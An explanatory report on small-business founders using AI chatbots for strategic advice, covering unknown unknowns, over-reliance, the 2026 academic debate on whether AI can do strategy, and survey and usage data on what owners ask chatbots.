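# AI advisers in founders' strategic decisions: over-reliance and the search for unknown unknowns

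## What founders ask AI advisers, and what an unknown unknown is

An AI adviser is a large language model (LLM) that somebody consults about running a business. Developers train LLMs, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on very large amounts of text, and the models answer in text. Some founders ask an ordinary chatbot, while others set one up to play a finance chief or a board member. A founder here is anyone who starts or runs a small firm and makes its main decisions, including market traders and heads of venture-backed startups. The practice is common. At least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT for a business in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026).

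The stakes are highest in strategic decisions, such as whether to borrow or what to work on next year. These decisions commit a firm's money or time, are hard to reverse and show their results late. It matters whether an AI adviser brings up important things the founder had not thought of or only supplies a plan that sounds right, and whether founders hand over judgement they would do better to keep.

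### A café owner asks for a plan

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a modestly profitable café wants to open a second one in an empty shop across town. She gives a chatbot her sales, her costs and a description of the new street, and asks it to write a plan for raising £80,000. The chatbot proposes a bank loan for most of the sum, crowdfunding for the rest, and a repayment schedule that draws on the first café's profits.

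Her message left out that the landlord can end the first café's lease in fourteen months, which would eliminate the profits meant to repay the loan. It also left out a personal guarantee, a promise to pay the company's debts herself if the company cannot. She signed it three years ago to buy an oven, but it covers anything the company later borrows from the same bank, including the new loan. If she follows the plan and the company can't repay that loan, she could lose her house, even if every sentence of the plan is true. Finally, she plans to make sandwiches in the old kitchen and sell them in the new shop, and in this example the law where she trades requires a full ingredients label on food packed away from where it is sold.

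An LLM builds an answer by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text is likely to come next, given all the text so far. It draws on general patterns learned in training and on details from the conversation, including any notes the product keeps from earlier chats, files the user attaches and web pages the model retrieves. The training text very probably included explanations of personal guarantees, but the model can't take a founder's own guarantee into account unless she attaches it or mentions it.

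*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a paper on how LLMs handle ambiguous questions, points out that a single best-guess answer to an incomplete request rests on hidden assumptions, and that mistakes in these can spread into later decisions. The café plan, for example, assumes that the first café will still have premises in its second year. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) describes a person who asks whether to take a job offer but doesn't mention that their partner has just lost a job. The model lacks that fact, and Litvak and Liu argue that it also lacks any representation of the kinds of fact it might be missing. The café owner is in much the same position with her guarantee, so she and the model can have a long, fluent conversation without mentioning it.

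### Unknown to whom

American defence engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the 1960s, long before it became famous. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, Feduzi and Runde define a known unknown as an event that the decision-maker imagines and thinks could really happen, and an unknown unknown as one that she does not imagine and so never considers. They give the example of a gambler who is about to bet on a seven-sided die but has never heard of such dice. A 7 is an unknown unknown to her but an ordinary prospect to whoever brought the die. It may well come up one time in seven, so an unknown unknown need not be rare.

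The definition must be slightly wider for founders, because something like a lease clause is a present fact rather than an event. Here, an unknown unknown is anything that would change a founder's decision but that the founder does not know to ask about.

A founder therefore cannot list her own unknown unknowns. As the psychologist Michael Smithson explains in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, a person can say what somebody else is unaware of, but cannot name something she is unaware of at that moment. Smithson recommends spending time with people who know different things, which most of us avoid by befriending people like ourselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Discovering “Unk-Unks”* describes two would-be founders who wanted to put low climbing walls into fitness studios. A climbing friend thought the idea was sure to succeed, while a woman who went to the gym three times a week thought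 it had no chance. The pair then set out to find their unknown unknowns. A chatbot trained on text from every trade looks like a cheap substitute for people who know different things, and this is the main reason to hope that it might help.

Smithson also separates unawareness from false conviction, where a person thinks she knows and is wrong. If the café owner has simply forgotten the guarantee, an adviser can remind her by asking, "Have you guaranteed any of the company's debts?" If she believes it lapsed when she paid off the oven, she will confidently answer no, and only checking the document will help.

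### Where the missing knowledge is

What an adviser could do about an unknown unknown depends on where the knowledge sits.

Experts already know some of a founder's unknown unknowns, which this report calls expert matters. A food-safety officer would mention the labelling duty within minutes, and anyone who thinks to look can find the rule in print.

Local facts, such as the landlord's clause, the exact wording of the guarantee, or a notice of eight months' roadworks outside the new shop, have to be found by checking the firm's records or surroundings. Often a local fact and a matter of expert knowledge do harm only in combination. The owner may remember signing something for the oven, and a banker knows that guarantees can cover later loans, but neither alone sees the danger to the owner's house. In a reply to a reader, Smithson agrees that unforeseen relationships between things people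 already know about are an important class of unknown unknown, and gives the example of two medicines that interact.

Undiscovered facts are those that nobody knows yet. For example, people on the new street might treat the café as an office, buying one coffee and staying all afternoon. The blog Reaction Wheel (2022) distinguishes knowledge in other people's heads, which a startup founder can reach through interviews and reasoning, from knowledge that does not exist until a founder creates it. *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006) mentions Java, which Sun Microsystems began as a remote control and operating system for household devices. Java ended up as a programming language for the World Wide Web, an outcome no adviser could have told Sun about in advance because the Web did not exist when the project started.

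Feduzi and Runde similarly divide unknowns into knowable ones, which enough evidence would have revealed at the time, and unknowable ones, which no existing evidence would have revealed. They count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as knowable because the North American air-defence command had already run simulations of airliners hitting the World Trade Center.

An adviser can be of some use even when the relevant facts are undiscovered. Loch and colleagues argue that a team can work out which parts of a venture are likely to hold surprises, though not what the surprises will be, by breaking the venture into sub-problems and looking for gaps in its own knowledge. Their evidence is a case study of one startup, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. For the parts with such gaps, they recommend trial and error, or several trials in parallel. "You know very little about the lunch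 trade on that street, so run a stall there for a month" is good advice of this kind, even if the adviser has no idea what the founder will learn.

### Known unknowns and Knightian uncertainty

Next year's interest rate is a known unknown for the café owner. She can ask about it, budget for a bad case or fix the rate.

People often confuse this distinction with another one from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where one knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, as an insurer does with kitchen fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to belong to any such group, so that there is no distribution to consult. Whether this café will succeed on this street is uncertain in Knight's sense, but the owner is fully aware of the question and lacks only a probability.

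Loch and colleagues write a venture's payoff as Π(ω, A), where A is the set of actions the team takes and ω = (w₁, …, w_N) lists everything else that affects the result. Under risk, the team has the whole list and the probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, it has the list without the probabilities. With unknown unknowns, it has only the first n entries and unknowingly treats the other N − n as fixed at default values. The café owner's reckoning has no entry for "the first café keeps its premises", so she assumes that it will without noticing. That assumption may be false, and she also overlooks actions that make sense only once the entry is on the list, such as getting the landlord to give up the clause before she signs for the loan.

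### Counting the warnings

Two standard measures from research on search engines can measure how well an adviser raises unknown unknowns. Recall is the share of important matters that the adviser raises, and precision is the share of the adviser's warnings that are important.

Suppose an accountant, a solicitor and an experienced restaurateur go through the café owner's papers and agree on five matters that would change her decision: the lease, the guarantee, the labelling duty, a sales-tax threshold that the second site would push her over, and a ban on cooking in the new unit. She asks the chatbot what could go wrong, and it lists 20 warnings, four of which match the experts' list. The chatbot's recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

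Neither number is enough alone. An adviser that listed every known business hazard would have a recall near 100% and be useless. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, cautions that the volume of AI analysis could overwhelm entrepreneurs and get in the way of deciding. If each warning takes an hour to check, the owner needs 20 hours to find the four good ones. An adviser that gave three warnings, two of them good, would take her only three hours to check, but its recall would be 40%. Which adviser is better depends on what each one misses. Recall counts all five matters equally, so 80% overstates the value of the list of 20 if the matter it misses is the guarantee.

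The scoring also depends on who decides what counts. Litvak and Liu have a helpful category, decision-flip claims, for facts whose absence could make a recommendation unsafe. For each of 30 invented requests for everyday advice, annotators listed these facts, usually two or three, separately from a longer list of facts that would only improve the answer. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, a heart condition is a decision flip, while free time is on the longer list. For a founder, the equivalent test would be whether each warning could change what she does.

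A scorer has to decide whether a general warning such as "Review your lease", which applies to any tenant, counts as raising the landlord's clause. A reasonable rule is to count it if it would send the owner to the right page. Recall must also be measured against a complete list. Experts can list expert matters and local facts, but not facts that nobody has discovered, so any recall figure leaves those out. A high figure also does not prove that the owner learned anything, since she may have already known four of the five items.

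### Following advice and rejecting it

After an AI adviser raises a matter, the founder still has to act. Researchers call what people do with advice "reliance" and distinguish it from trust, which is how people feel about the adviser. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the definitions. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect AI advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling the two apart and acting accordingly. For a founder, advice that is sound in general but does not fit the firm counts as incorrect.

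| | She follows it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right for the firm | Appropriate reliance: the chatbot suggests having a solicitor read her old guarantee, and she does | Under-reliance: she waves the suggestion away and signs for the loan |
| Advice wrong for the firm | Over-reliance: she borrows on the plan's repayment schedule | Appropriate reliance: she reads her lease and throws the schedule out |

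One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search and checking. The café owner would normally ring her accountant before borrowing £80,000, but she doesn't because the plan looks finished.

The table is easy to fill in a laboratory, where participants answer a question before and after seeing the AI's answer, and the experimenter knows the truth. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance, for instance, when a person starts with the right answer and switches after receiving wrong advice. The same paper notes that researchers cannot infer any reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. That is a serious gap for founders. The café owner wanted a second site before she opened the chatbot, and the plan supported one, so this method cannot show whether she relied on it. Most of the laboratory evidence also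 comes from people unlike her. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis found with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, 20 used novices.

The table is even harder to fill in for strategic decisions, starting with its rows. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interactive Reasoning* that many everyday decisions have no clear-cut answer and depend on the person's own circumstances and trade-offs. An LLM's reply also rarely consists of a single recommendation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what to record when a user accepts a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. For open-ended questions, they propose judging by outcomes, so that a person has over-relied if she relied on the model and did not get the result she wanted. Where the consequences take time, they propose waiting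 days or weeks to find out.

For a café, the wait is more like three years, and even then the outcome can mislead. If the owner follows the plan, the landlord happens not to use the clause, and both cafés thrive, the outcome suggests that she relied on the advice appropriately, even though she risked her house without knowing it. If a burst water main closes the new shop, sound advice looks bad. If she turns the plan down, nobody will ever know how the second café would have done.

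For a single founder, most cells stay blank. Comparing many firms avoids part of this problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a trial with 640 Kenyan business owners that randomly assigned who got an AI adviser. Such a trial can show whether having the adviser raised profits, but measuring how often owners followed bad advice requires a record of what each owner was told and did.

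### Help with a task, and help choosing the task

The café owner had already made the strategic decision to open a second café when she asked the chatbot for a fundraising plan. She did not ask whether she should open it, or whether the money and her next two years would do more good in the first one.

In their article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers who ran the Kenyan trial distinguish help with a task from help choosing one. They write that owners need help deciding which problem to tackle and which advice applies to their situation, as well as help with tasks such as writing an email. A founder who delegates a task still chooses the goal and can check the result against it, for example by seeing whether a fundraising plan adds up to £80,000. If she delegates the choice of task, she can't check the answer this way, because the goal is what she asked for. For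 Ibrahim and colleagues, over-reliance includes both accepting a wrong output and handing over a decision one should have kept.

The two requests can also go wrong in different ways. A request for a plan doesn't cover the lease or the guarantee, so a chatbot can do exactly what the owner asked without mentioning either. "What should I work on this year?" is broader, and a good adviser might well respond by asking how secure the first café is. But the owner is then relying on the chatbot for the judgement that depends most on local facts, which it has only if she supplies them.

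## Theoretical arguments about what a model trained on past text can reveal

The gap in the café owner's message is one case of a general argument against AI advisers:

1. A model has nothing to work from except past text and the prompt.
2. The prompt leaves out whatever the founder does not know to mention.
3. So the model can raise only matters that are common to firms like hers.

The argument's wording is a composite, but strategy scholars have defended most of its parts. If the argument holds, a chatbot could tell the owner about food labels but never about her landlord's clause. This conclusion is roughly true, but it matters much less than it appears to.

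### Nothing but past text and the prompt

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine an LLM in 1633 trained on everything scholars had published by then. If asked about Galileo, it would call the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun a delusion, because books that put the Earth at the centre vastly outnumbered the rest. Scholars of the period also published astrology, and the model would have no way to tell that Galileo was right and the astrologers were wrong. On this view, an LLM's true statements are a side effect of people having written down the truth more often than the falsehood.

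Felin and Holweg argue that people, unlike a model trained on past text, can hold a belief that the existing data don't support and work out from it which experiment to run next. They call this mismatch between belief and data a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. The Wright brothers split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and from that worked out what data they needed and what to try. A founder who opens a kind of shop that everyone expects to fail is doing the same on a smaller scale.

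McBride (2026) reaches a similar position in *Mean Articulation Machines* by examining how LLMs choose words. At each step, a few candidates for the next piece of text have most of the probability, and the software normally picks one of these. The output therefore leans towards what people have written most often about the subject. McBride cites tests by McCoy and colleagues (2023) in which accuracy on birthdays was 99% for very famous people and about 23% for people seldom mentioned in the training text.

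McBride's business example is the iPhone. In 2006 the industry assumed that a good phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and a 3G connection. Apple went against all five assumptions at once. McBride argues that an LLM of the time would have designed something like an improved BlackBerry. A user could tell the model to reject conventional wisdom, but McBride replies that the user would have to know which parts to reject.

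McBride's evidence includes no models released after 2025. The prediction that LLMs of the current design will never make a scientific breakthrough was wrong about mathematics, where AI models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI could find the next iPhone, because a computer can check a proof line by line and can't do the same for a business plan.

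In the café's case, past text already covers the expert matters, and McBride grants that most strategic tasks fall within LLMs' competence. The frequency effect still has some influence. Thousands of web pages probably discuss food labelling, while the ban on cooking in the new unit may appear in a single planning notice. Web search can partly make up for this if the notice is online and the model looks for it.

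No adviser can supply undiscovered facts, but a model can still suggest a test like the trial lunch stall, because "test it cheaply first" is among the most common pieces of advice in business writing. Felin and Holweg's objection applies more to the choice of what to test, which on their account comes from the founder's own theory of why the café will work.

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, make the same point about the future, arguing that Knightian uncertainty presents entrepreneurs with four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. For the café owner, these might mean that she doesn't know her guarantee covers the new loan, that the street's future is not yet determined, that customers may start using cafés in a new way, and that a rival may respond to her opening and she may then respond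 to the rival. The paper finds areas of computational irreducibility here, meaning processes whose outcome nobody can calculate faster than by letting them run. This seriously limits forecasts of whether the second café will succeed, but it hardly affects whether a model can remind the owner about a document she has already signed. Of the four problems, only actor ignorance is close to an unknown unknown in this report's sense.

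### What the founder leaves out

The second premise looks true by definition, but a founder can fail to mention a fact and still give signs of it.

The café owner did give the chatbot her costs. They include rent, so she has a landlord, and landlords can sometimes end leases early. If they also include repayments on the oven, a bank has lent money to her company, and banks that lend to small companies often ask the owner for a guarantee. Adding two numbers would show whether the second site would push her over the sales-tax threshold. An experienced banker would draw these inferences easily, and the first two premises don't rule out a model doing the same.

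A model can also ask the founder questions. Under the sceptical argument, it can still raise matters that are common to similar firms, but the argument leaves out that such a question can lead her to disclose a fact specific to her firm. For example, any tenant could be asked "When is the earliest your landlord could end the lease?", but the answer depends on her lease. Professionals' checklists work in the same way. If she attaches the lease itself, the clause is in the prompt and the second premise no longer holds for that clause.

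How far this works in practice is less clear. *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects short essays by scholars who disagree. In it, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes that LLMs can help by pointing out possible gaps in a vaguely stated problem. She also cites Fu and colleagues (2025), who show that LLMs can be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information, even though they are good at finding a small detail in a long document. Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays came out but wrote as an academic, notes that the most common AI tools have little access to the context that strategy requires. Some local facts are also not recorded anywhere. McBride's examples include hunches and relationships built on trust, and another might be the reason a café owner's best baker is thinking of leaving.

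### Only what is common

In an essay in the same collection, Teppo Felin argues that advice that is right on average can be wrong for a particular strategic decision. AI learns from populations what works across many cases, but in Felin's view the actor making the decision may have circumstances and beliefs unlike anyone else's.

This is a good objection to letting a chatbot choose the café's direction, but a weaker one to using it to look for hazards. Strategy scholars cite Galileo and the iPhone to explain lasting advantage over rivals, and an idea that every rival can get from the same chatbot gives no such advantage. But the owner can avoid losing her house without a rare idea, if somebody brings up a fairly ordinary fact about bank lending at the right moment.

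So the value of common knowledge depends on what harms small firms. If most of the damage comes from problems an accountant sees every month, such as unread leases, late tax registrations and forgotten guarantees, a model that can raise only common matters could prevent much of it. The model will be of little help if most of the damage comes from facts peculiar to each firm, which no standard question would bring out. Neither Felin, Holweg and McBride nor their opponents measure how much damage comes from each source, but researchers could start by examining the files of failed firms.

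### Csaszar's case for AI

The opposing argument starts from what economists call bounded rationality. Strategy research has long assumed that people decide with limited attention, memory and computing power, so they consider a few options and settle for one that looks good enough. In the *Dialogue and Debate*, Felipe Csaszar argues that AI works under different and looser limits, and that firms can use it to relax the human ones. Csaszar calls this "unbounding rationality".

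Csaszar divides strategic thinking into representation, search and aggregation. Representation is the decision-maker's picture of the problem, and an AI system's picture can include far more interacting parts than a person can keep in mind. Search means looking for alternatives, and software can go through millions of them. Aggregation means combining different people's judgements, and Csaszar suggests that a panel of simulated experts could do this without the social friction of a real meeting. The café owner compared one site with none, whereas such a system might compare opening a second site, extending the hours, starting a delivery round and taking on a catering contract, and have a simulated banker and a simulated rival criticise each option. In the notation of Loch and colleagues, AI would increase n, the number of factors she takes into account.

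Csaszar answers the objection that AI looks backwards by arguing that people, too, learn only from past experience. AI can outperform people without thinking as they do, just as a dishwasher cleans plates without copying how people wash them. Chess and Go programs beat every human player by combining a fairly rough judgement of each position with an enormous search. Karim Lakhani, another contributor, adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge and that even the Wright brothers built on thirty years of other people's research. He also objects to comparing AI with a perfect reasoner. In a German study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. This point is stronger for founders than for large companies, because for many founders the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no adviser at all.

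Felin replies to the argument from search that the number of possible combinations is astronomical, nearly all are useless, and only a theory can pick out the few worth considering. Under the rules of chess, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but Csaszar concedes that strategy has no such signal. On this account, AI will learn strategy only if researchers make it verifiable, with benchmarks that score decisions against real outcomes.

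The systems Csaszar defends also differ from what founders use. Csaszar calls the chief executive who asks an LLM "What should I do?" a caricature, and has in mind systems that join several models to private data, simulations and experiments. The café owner's evening with a chatbot is much closer to the caricature. Csaszar's early evidence is closer to her case. In a 2024 study with Ketkar and Kim, experienced investors on average rated an LLM's business plans above plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a leading startup accelerator, a programme that trains and funds new firms. The investors judged only the written plans, so the study doesn't show how the businesses would have performed.

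### The 2026 debate and its two ladders

The essays by Felin, Csaszar and the others grew out of a conference in August 2025, and *Strategy Science* published them in a special issue in March 2026. One contributor, Mari Sako, argues that strategy begins with framing the problem, and that a fast AI search for solutions cannot make up for a badly chosen problem. Strategists, unlike exam candidates, have to find the question themselves. The café owner skipped that step when she asked for a fundraising plan, and this was her first mistake.

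The issue's editors try to organise the dispute in their introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They separate how hard a strategic question is from how much authority a firm will give an AI system to act on it, and present each as a ladder. The causal ladder extends a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and ranks questions by the depth of causal reasoning they require. The café examples here are illustrations.

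| Level | What the strategist asks | The café owner's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if this continues? | Will lunch sales keep growing? |
| 2 | What happens if I take a familiar action? | What would a 5% price rise do to sales? |
| 3 | What if we did something new to us that others have tried? | Would a monthly subscription, as at a gym, work for coffee? |
| 4 | What new kind of business would make this possible? | How could a café earn money from people who stay all afternoon? |

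The editors judge AI strong at level 1 and useful at level 2. At the upper levels, they see it as an assistant that can suggest analogies or expose hidden assumptions, while people frame the problem and make the decision. Level 4 ideas are also the hardest to check, because most of the data needed to test them don't exist until somebody pays to launch them.

The delegation ladder has four tiers. AI first gathers information, like an analyst, then proposes options, like an associate. At the third tier it makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, like a unit manager, and at the top it makes decisions that commit the whole firm, like a chief executive. How far AI moves up depends on whether the firm can score its decisions repeatedly, contain or reverse its mistakes, and define a good result, and on whether someone is accountable. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues conclude that AI will enter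 strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where its reasoning is deepest. They cite algorithmic trading, where firms handed control to machines fairly quickly once a clear measure showed that the machines did better.

For the café, the claim implies that software should be setting the milk order long before it chooses a second site. The order repeats every week and a mistake means a few pints too many or too few, whereas choosing the site is a single decision that takes years to judge and puts the owner's house at risk.

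This seems right about a careful company, where a board or a finance department can refuse to hand over authority, but a founder like the café owner has nobody to do that. She can ask a chatbot a chief executive's question on her first evening with it, and nobody will ask to see its track record. The four conditions describe when delegation would be sensible, and people over-rely on strategic advice when they delegate without them. This is more likely in a firm of one because typing a question is so easy.

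### Why a fluent plan is weak evidence

The two camps agree that the fluency of LLMs can mislead people. Felin and Holweg write that it "dupes us" into seeing intelligence, and Csaszar warns that it can make people overconfident. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose half of all business plans are sound. People who don't understand a business tend to write muddled plans for it, so say that 90% of people's sound plans read well, but only 30% of their unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, 45 are sound and read well, and 15 are unsound and read well, so a plan that reads well has a 75% chance of being sound (45 out of 60). A chatbot writes clearly about almost everything, so say that 99% of its sound plans read well, and 95% of its unsound ones. A chatbot's plan that reads well then has a 51% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% that the reader started with.

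The important figure is the ratio between the two percentages, which has dropped from 3 to about 1.04. Good prose used to be some evidence that the writer had taken trouble over the firm, because writing well and understanding the firm both took work. Good prose now takes almost no effort, but checking whether the plan fits takes as much work as before, because somebody still has to read the lease, find the guarantee and ring the council. If the plan fails the check, the chatbot can produce another in a minute that is just as readable and also has to be checked.

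An experiment in the special issue, summarised in its introductory essay, found this pattern in a related task. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how well people and eight LLMs found analogies for business problems. The models rarely missed a valid analogy but often added false ones that were internally coherent. People missed many valid analogies but seldom misapplied one. In the terms used for the earlier warning count, the models had high recall and low precision. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination*, a paper on entrepreneurship, suggests on similar grounds that entrepreneurs may become less important as a source of creative ideas than as a check on the machine's ideas.

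James Evans, a sociologist in the debate, adds that commercial AI systems make the problem worse by considering several possibilities and then presenting a single polished recommendation, which invites automation bias. He would rather they show the disagreement.

### Where the two sides predict different things

Sako thinks that much of the quarrel comes from different definitions of strategy. Data could settle some of the rest.

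One disagreement is about whether AI leads people toward or away from unusual choices. Felin cites a study by Bonelli (2025) of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They became better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare, very large successes. Those tools were not chatbots, but if founders respond the same way, firms with AI advisers should choose more similar plans and produce fewer extreme successes. Csaszar predicts that systems combining idea generation, evaluation and large-scale search will find alternatives that human teams overlook. A trial could test these views by comparing how much choices and results vary among firms with and without AI advisers, since a change in average profit would fit either view. It would need a great many firms because extreme successes are rare.

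Csaszar also predicts that several AI agents arguing will beat a single prompt on novelty, feasibility and foresight. The sceptical argument implies that debate should do little to uncover local facts, since agents given the same prompt all lack the facts it omits. An experimenter could test this by writing cases like the café's, each with a decisive fact that the founder doesn't mention, and giving them to one model, to a group of debating models, to a model that may ask questions and to a model that has the firm's files. If debate alone revealed the hidden facts, prompts would have to contain more clues than sceptics suppose. If only the questions and the files helped, a founder would do better to upload documents such as her lease than to have several models debate.

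It is becoming possible to run the 1633 thought experiment. Felin points to Ranke-4B, a family of language models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on text from before fixed dates between 1913 and 1946. Felin says that such models merely repeat the dominant beliefs of their time, but reports no scores, and the models are far smaller than today's leading ones. A proper test would ask a large model of this kind to rank real ventures founded after its cut-off date, including some that most experts of the day expected to fail. If Felin is right, the model would do no better on those than the experts did. Csaszar treats foresight as prediction, which AI can learn if someone scores its predictions, and researchers have begun to score recent models in a forecasting contest on Kickstarter campaigns and in a strategy simulation.

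## Usage records and surveys: what founders ask for

Whether a chatbot mentions the café owner's guarantee depends partly on what she asks it. The companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of such requests, but they publish only totals, and they have a commercial interest in how those totals look. Surveys and interviews add the owners' own accounts.

### Marketing copy, and a tenth on the law

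OpenAI's figure of four million Americans using ChatGPT for a business comes from *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026). Wadman used an automated classifier to sort the March 2026 messages of a random sample of over 300,000 US users on consumer plans. The classifier counted people only if their messages linked them to a venture and showed either real activity or a specific idea they were exploring. Wadman treats four million as a lower bound because the classifier left out anything it could not distinguish from employee work, freelancing or gig work, and the sample had no business accounts. According to OpenAI, 71% of these users already ran a business and 29% were planning one.

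The analysis lists the five largest uses for each group:

| Use | Already running a business | Planning one |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and copywriting | 26% | 15% |
| Customer communication | 11% | not in top five |
| Legal and compliance | 10% | 10% |
| Branding and identity | 9% | 15% |
| Sales and business development | 7% | not in top five |
| Product and software development | not in top five | 13% |
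| Business ideation and validation | not in top five | 6% |

Neither list includes raising money or choosing what to work on. If OpenAI had a category for either, it made up at most 7% of use among active owners and 6% among prospective ones. Testing a business idea is the category in the table closest to a strategic decision, and it accounts for 6% of use among prospective owners, who are at the stage when the question is easiest to ask.

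The legal category does not separate known unknowns from unknown unknowns. It would presumably include both "Write a privacy notice for my website" and "Which laws apply to a café that sells sandwiches made elsewhere?" A founder who asks for the notice already knows about the duty, while one who asks which laws apply is looking for duties she has not heard of. OpenAI's example of a contractor who asks ChatGPT to explain a permitting requirement is a known unknown, because the contractor has already heard of the permit.

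The categories also don't separate asking what to do from asking how to do it. A classifier might separate them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used one on sessions with Claude Code, its tool for writing software, to attribute each decision to the user or the model. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to build it. I expect founders to differ from programmers here, though it's hard to guess in which direction.

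### How many owners plan with AI

Message counts understate the importance of strategic questions. The café owner might ask for a social media post every day but ask only once about opening a second site, the decision that puts her house at risk. In a log, that question is one conversation among hundreds. A survey that asks firms what they use AI for counts both uses equally.

The best large survey of this kind is the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026). The banks surveyed 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 employees between September and November 2025, and 46% of the firms used AI. Among those users, 83% used it for writing or marketing and 51% for planning or analysis, so roughly 23% of all the firms used it for planning or analysis. That category could include both a sales spreadsheet and a decision to borrow. The banks warn that the sample is not random, and they report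 separately on firms without employees, whose owners probably have the fewest people to ask.

Accuracy was the users' most common complaint, at 46%, which shows that many owners do not take AI output on trust. But they can complain only about errors they have noticed. An owner may spot a wrong figure in a loan plan, but nothing in the plan will alert her to a guarantee it never mentions.

In the same survey, 59% of firms with debt had secured it with a personal guarantee. Since 31% of firms had no debt, an owner or someone else was personally liable for debt at about four in ten of all firms. This supports the argument that a model could prevent serious harm even if it could raise only common matters. The evidence would be stronger if the banks had also asked how many owners remembered what they had signed.

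### Work outside the founder's trade

The café owner can judge a flyer for her own café, but probably not the small print of a loan. In *Work at the Frontier*, another OpenAI study, Chin and Richmond (2026) measured how often people use ChatGPT for work outside their own occupation. They matched each of over 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups to an activity in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, then compared that activity with the sender's stated job. Generic work such as writing emails made up 61.5% of messages, and 16.8% concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Excluding generic work, that second share was 43.5%.

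Among users who sent a typical number of messages, the overall share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to turn to. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is small, the share shows no steady trend among the heaviest users, and the number of seats on a ChatGPT account is not the number of people in the firm.

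None of the eight groups is for business owners, and the measure would hardly work for them. A small-business owner's job includes finance, law, marketing and sales, so any question she asks about these subjects falls within her job, even if she knows little about them.

In Chin and Richmond's study, when people outside marketing asked for help with marketing, 25% of their messages were about developing promotional materials and 6.5% were about developing marketing plans or strategies. Chin and Richmond did not observe whether anybody used the output or whether a specialist reviewed it.

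Some owners still value the specialist. *Clients Believe AI Will Not and Cannot Replace Their Accountant* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a survey of 350 small-business owners by Karbon, which sells practice management software. Most owners named something other than a technical skill as what an accountant offers that AI can't. Their answers included proactive care and knowledge of their history and goals, which are close to what an adviser needs to raise a matter the client hasn't asked about. However, accountants are the natural buyers of Karbon's software and would welcome this result. Owners who value their accountant may also still not consult one before taking out a loan.

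### What founders say about delegating

Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School asked 199 founders of North American technology startups about handing customer service to AI. The blog post *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises their June 2026 working paper. On average, the founders estimated a 74% chance that they would give the work to people using AI, compared with 42% for people alone and 39% for AI alone.

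The founders also estimated how often AI could handle an enquiry as well as a skilled person, and those with similar estimates still differed widely in what they would delegate. Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly assigned founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. The optimistic version raised estimates of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points and willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. If strategic decisions work the same way, telling founders how accurate a model is will change their reliance only a little. They may well not, because customer service, unlike strategy, repeats daily and is something a founder can check, and two-thirds of these firms sold something with generative AI in it.

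The interview evidence is closer to strategy but thinner. *GenAI and Early-Stage Venture Creation*, a University of Gothenburg study, draws on interviews with 20 founders and startup experts in Silicon Valley. Founders often said AI had become part of how they think, including how they develop ideas and make decisions. The hosts of The Accounting Podcast talk about owners who use AI as a de facto finance chief. So some founders do ask a chatbot what to do, but neither source reports how common this is. A founder who says AI helped her think might mean either that it found a flaw in her plan or that it made the plan sound better.

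### Who leads the conversation

Records of conversations with Claude come closer to measuring control. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website in April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, a model answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic paid for the runs. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block unwelcome findings.

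Of the conversations whose stakes the model could assess, 56% involved work that was at least "consequential", roughly meaning it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could cost a lot. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest of nine subject areas, with about 24% of its conversations in the top tier, "high-stakes". Business support ranked second. These categories are areas of work, so they don't separate an employee drafting a memo from an owner deciding whether to borrow.

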